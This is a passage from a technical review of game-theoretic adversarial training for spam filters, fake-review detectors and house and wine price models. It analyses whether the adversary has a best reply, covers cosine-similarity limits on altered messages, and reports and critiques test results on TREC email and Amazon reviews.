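To show that the adversary can have several best replies, the group considered a generator that produces a single message. If θ is a best reply, replacing each α with −α and each β with 2z − β gives another. With z = 0.7, for example, α = 100 and β = 0.5 become −100 and 0.9, and α(z − β) is 20 both times. But both settings generate the same message, so the learner's loss is the same. This tie therefore matters no more to a pessimistic learner than a tie between two messages with identical features in the 2011 model.

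A more basic problem also seems to be that the adversary has no best reply to any filter with a non-zero weight. Suppose the word "prize" has a positive weight, so the adversary wants its feature as close to 0 as possible. With α = 1 and a draw of 0.5, the feature is 0.047 at β = 2, 0.0009 at β = 4 and 0.00002 at β = 6. It never reaches 0, and the model doesn't limit β, so the adversary can always do slightly better by raising β. S(w) is then empty, and the learner's inner maximum is undefined.

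Limits on α and β would ensure that a best reply exists. The adversary could lower all its messages' scores at once, so it would then remove nearly every suspicious word and add nearly every innocent one, producing emails that get through but sell nothing. It would also have no reason to accept a higher score on one message to lower another's, as it did in the tie where the learner lost 2.97.

The solution method still returns a filter, probably because the generator is almost flat. The group started every α at 1,000, so if a draw is 0.05 away from β, the slope of the feature with respect to β is less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which is effectively zero. For most draws, the adversary's equations therefore hold almost exactly before the method changes anything. The final filter may depend more on the spam the generator produced at the start than on any optimisation by the adversary.

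This would explain why the results depended so heavily on the starting value of β. The most reliable approach was to set β so that the generated messages used each word about as often as a random sample of real messages did. (The printed formula looks like a slip. It sets β to the share of messages that contain the word, but β is the share without it, so a word found in 3% of the sample would appear in 97% of the generated messages.) The starting value of λ also affected performance, with no clear pattern.

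### Tests on later mail and reviews

The group tested the filter on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 that they had compiled from the TREC collections, and on 3,185,845 real and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each dataset, using the 1,000 most common words, and tested on the rest year by year.

They scored the filters with P4, a measure that gives equal weight to the two classes. The F-measure can overstate a filter's performance when most mail is spam. If 60 of 100 messages are spam, a filter that blocks everything has an F-measure of 0.75 but a P4 of 0.

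The amount of generated data ranged from 5% to 25% of the spam or fake reviews in the training set, in seven settings. The table compares the new filter with the 2011 Stackelberg filter.

| Collection | Years | Result for the 2024 filter |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | from 2003 | better in every year for at least one setting |
| Amazon | 2004 to 2006 | worse for all settings |
| Amazon | from 2007 | as good or better in every year for at least one setting |
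| Amazon | 2012 to 2014 | better for all settings |

On TREC mail up to 2001, the new filter generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression. The group suggest that the generated messages resembled spam from later years more than spam from just after training.

It is easy for at least one of seven settings to beat the 2011 filter. If each had an independent, even chance of doing so in a given year, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. The settings are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. A provider also has to choose one setting before the year begins. The Amazon results for 2012 to 2014 are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this choice. The smallest amounts of generated data, 5% and 7.5%, also did best consistently, which gives a provider some guidance. With 25%, the filter had the worst score on TREC in every year but one.

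As in the 2011 tests, the senders were not responding to the filters, so the results can't show whether the new filter would still work against an adversary who knew its weights.

### Keeping the altered message similar

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, tried to make the adversary more realistic. They give it m real messages to alter and require each altered message to stay similar to the original. BERT, a language model from Google, first turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The altered vector x must then satisfy

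x·x⁰ / (‖x‖ ‖x⁰‖) ≥ δ,

where x⁰ is the original vector. The left-hand side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

In one example, a phishing email warns that the reader's account "has been compromised". A version that says the account "is in danger" has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and gives the adversary a loss of 0.869. A string of meaningless letters gives a lower loss, 0.443, but its similarity is only 0.735. The adversary would choose the meaningless string if there were no minimum similarity, but a threshold of 0.9 rules it out.

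The limit complicates the equations because, for each message, either the similarity equals δ or the limit has no effect on the solution. Benfield and colleagues turn these conditions into equations with the Fischer–Burmeister function, √(a² + b²) − a − b, which is zero exactly when neither a nor b is negative and at least one of them is zero. They then apply a version of the Levenberg–Marquardt method that can handle the function's corner at a = b = 0.

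The adversary can again have several equally good replies that all give the learner the same loss. The proof works by moving one feature's contribution to the score onto another feature, which leaves the score unchanged. For instance, if w = (2, 1), the vectors (1, 1) and (1.5, 0) both score 3. The learner's loss depends only on the score, so it is the same for both vectors.

The similarity limit also doesn't restrict a vector's length. Halving (1, 1) lowers its score from 3 to 1.5 but leaves its similarity to the original at 1. If every permitted direction has a positive score, the adversary can keep lowering the score by shrinking the vector towards zero, which the model excludes. If some permitted direction has a negative score, the adversary can keep lowering the score by lengthening the vector. The adversary therefore seems to have a best reply only when the lowest-scoring permitted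 direction scores exactly 0. Adding a limit on length would solve this problem, though the altered vector might still not correspond to any email a person could write.

The tests covered TREC mail up to 2006 and Amazon reviews up to 2012. With the best settings for each year, the new filter beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both collections. It improved on the 2024 filter only slightly, but its scores stayed in a far narrower range over 100 random starting points, with two altered messages and a threshold of 0.999.

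Some of that consistency comes from staying close to the ordinary filter, whose weights are the starting point. The table shows the Euclidean distance, taken across test years, between the median P4 and that of ordinary logistic regression.

| Altered messages, with δ = 0.999 | Distance from ordinary filter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0068 |
| 2 | 0.0147 |
| 5 | 0.0211 |
| 10 | 0.0214 |

The difference in any single year cannot exceed the combined distance, so with two altered messages the median filter's score was always within about 0.015 of logistic regression's. Loosening the threshold to 0.9 gave the adversary more freedom and consistently produced the lowest median scores.

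### Predicting a price instead of a class

The regression model that Benfield published with Phan Tu Vuong and Alain Zemkoho in 2025 uses the same approach to predict numbers. In their example, a surveyor values houses with a formula, and an owner whose house is 4 km from a railway station claims that it is closer. If yᵢ is the true value of house i and zᵢ is the value its owner wants, the costs are

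- learner: (1/n) Σ (w·Dᵢ − γᵢ)² + (1/m) Σ (w·x′ᵢ − yᵢ)²
- adversary: (1/m) Σ (w·x′ᵢ − zᵢ)²

Here the Dᵢ are n houses with honest descriptions and true values γᵢ, and the x′ᵢ are m altered descriptions. The adversary knows the weights and faces no penalty for changing a description, but each altered description must have a cosine similarity of at least δ to the original. By contrast, the wine producers in the game of Bishop and colleagues could change their data by any amount but faced a larger penalty for larger changes.

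The cosine limit has a serious gap here because it doesn't stop an owner from scaling every feature by the same positive factor. Suppose a house has features (0.6, 0.3) and the learner's weights are (0.5, 1), which give its correct value, 0.6. An owner who wants a value of 0.8 can multiply both features by 4/3 to get (0.8, 0.4). The cosine similarity between the new and original features is 1, so even the strictest threshold allows the change.

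The owner can do the same against any weights that give the original house a positive value. The learner's squared error on this house is then 0.04 whatever those weights are, so the learner can't reduce it by anticipating the change. Among such weights, the learner should commit to those that best fit the honest houses, which are the weights from ordinary regression on those houses. All of the owner's best replies produce the same prediction, so pessimism about ties doesn't matter in this model either.

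The equations for the solution do not lead there. Rescaling a house doesn't affect its similarity, so at a solution, a slight rescaling by the owner should not change either player's loss to first order. For the owner's loss, this means the prediction must be either the target or 0. If it is the target, a small rescaling changes the learner's loss unless the target is 0 or equals the true value. Outside those cases, the prediction must be 0, which an owner hoping for a high price is unlikely to choose. The equations therefore seem to have no sensible exact solution, and the Levenberg–Marquardt method can only return a compromise between them.

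Benfield tested the model on 4,898 wines with 11 features and 414 houses with 6 features, keeping 20% of each dataset for testing. The simulated adversary altered 10% of the test items (about 98 wines and 8 houses). It aimed for predictions two standard deviations above the true values, and each altered item had its own similarity threshold between 0.8 and 1.

With the best settings, the new model had a lower average error than both ordinary regression and a version of the 2011 Stackelberg model adapted to predict numbers. The paper presents the errors only in a graph. The error was lowest with δ = 0.95 and very few altered training items (one wine or two houses). As the number of altered items grew, the error eventually levelled off at about that of ordinary regression.

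This is limited evidence of resistance to attack, because the simulated adversary chose its changes against an initial set of weights and never responded to the final model. The results for houses also depend on only about eight altered items.

This model shows which original features the adversary changed, unlike the filters that work on vectors from BERT. For wine, residual sugar changed most, followed by acidity (pH) and sulphur dioxide, while chlorides changed little. For houses, the distance to the nearest station changed most. Benfield interprets a small change as a sign of vulnerability, because the adversary could fool the model with little effort. But a feature may also change little because it hardly affects the prediction, so lying about it would gain nothing. A surveyor who followed Benfield's interpretation would worry less about the station distance, even though the paper's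 own example is a lie about that distance.

### A reformulation from 2026

Stein and Zemkoho give a method for reducing pessimistic bilevel programmes in general to a single level. It replaces the maximum over the follower's best replies with an equivalent minimisation and merges this with the leader's own minimisation, much as Globerson and Roweis did for deleted words. Existing methods use a value function, which is itself the answer to an optimisation problem, or either-or conditions on the follower's solution; the new method uses neither. If the follower's loss is linear, the leader's is quadratic and all constraints are linear, the result is a quadratic programme with linear constraints.

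The necessary conditions then form a system with as many equations as unknowns, which Newton-type methods can solve directly. In preliminary experiments, algorithms based on the new form could outperform existing approaches to pessimistic problems. An optimal commitment may still not exist, as was the case with the Word and Broad filters under the pessimistic assumption.

The method does not directly fit the filters and price models above. It can replace the maximum with a minimisation only if the leader's loss is concave in the follower's choice, meaning it never curves upwards. The learner's logistic loss and squared error both curve upwards as the adversary changes its data. Stein and Zemkoho also give what they believe are the first conditions that guarantee that a solution to the equations of a pessimistic programme is a local optimum. These conditions cover only solutions at which the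 follower has a single best reply.
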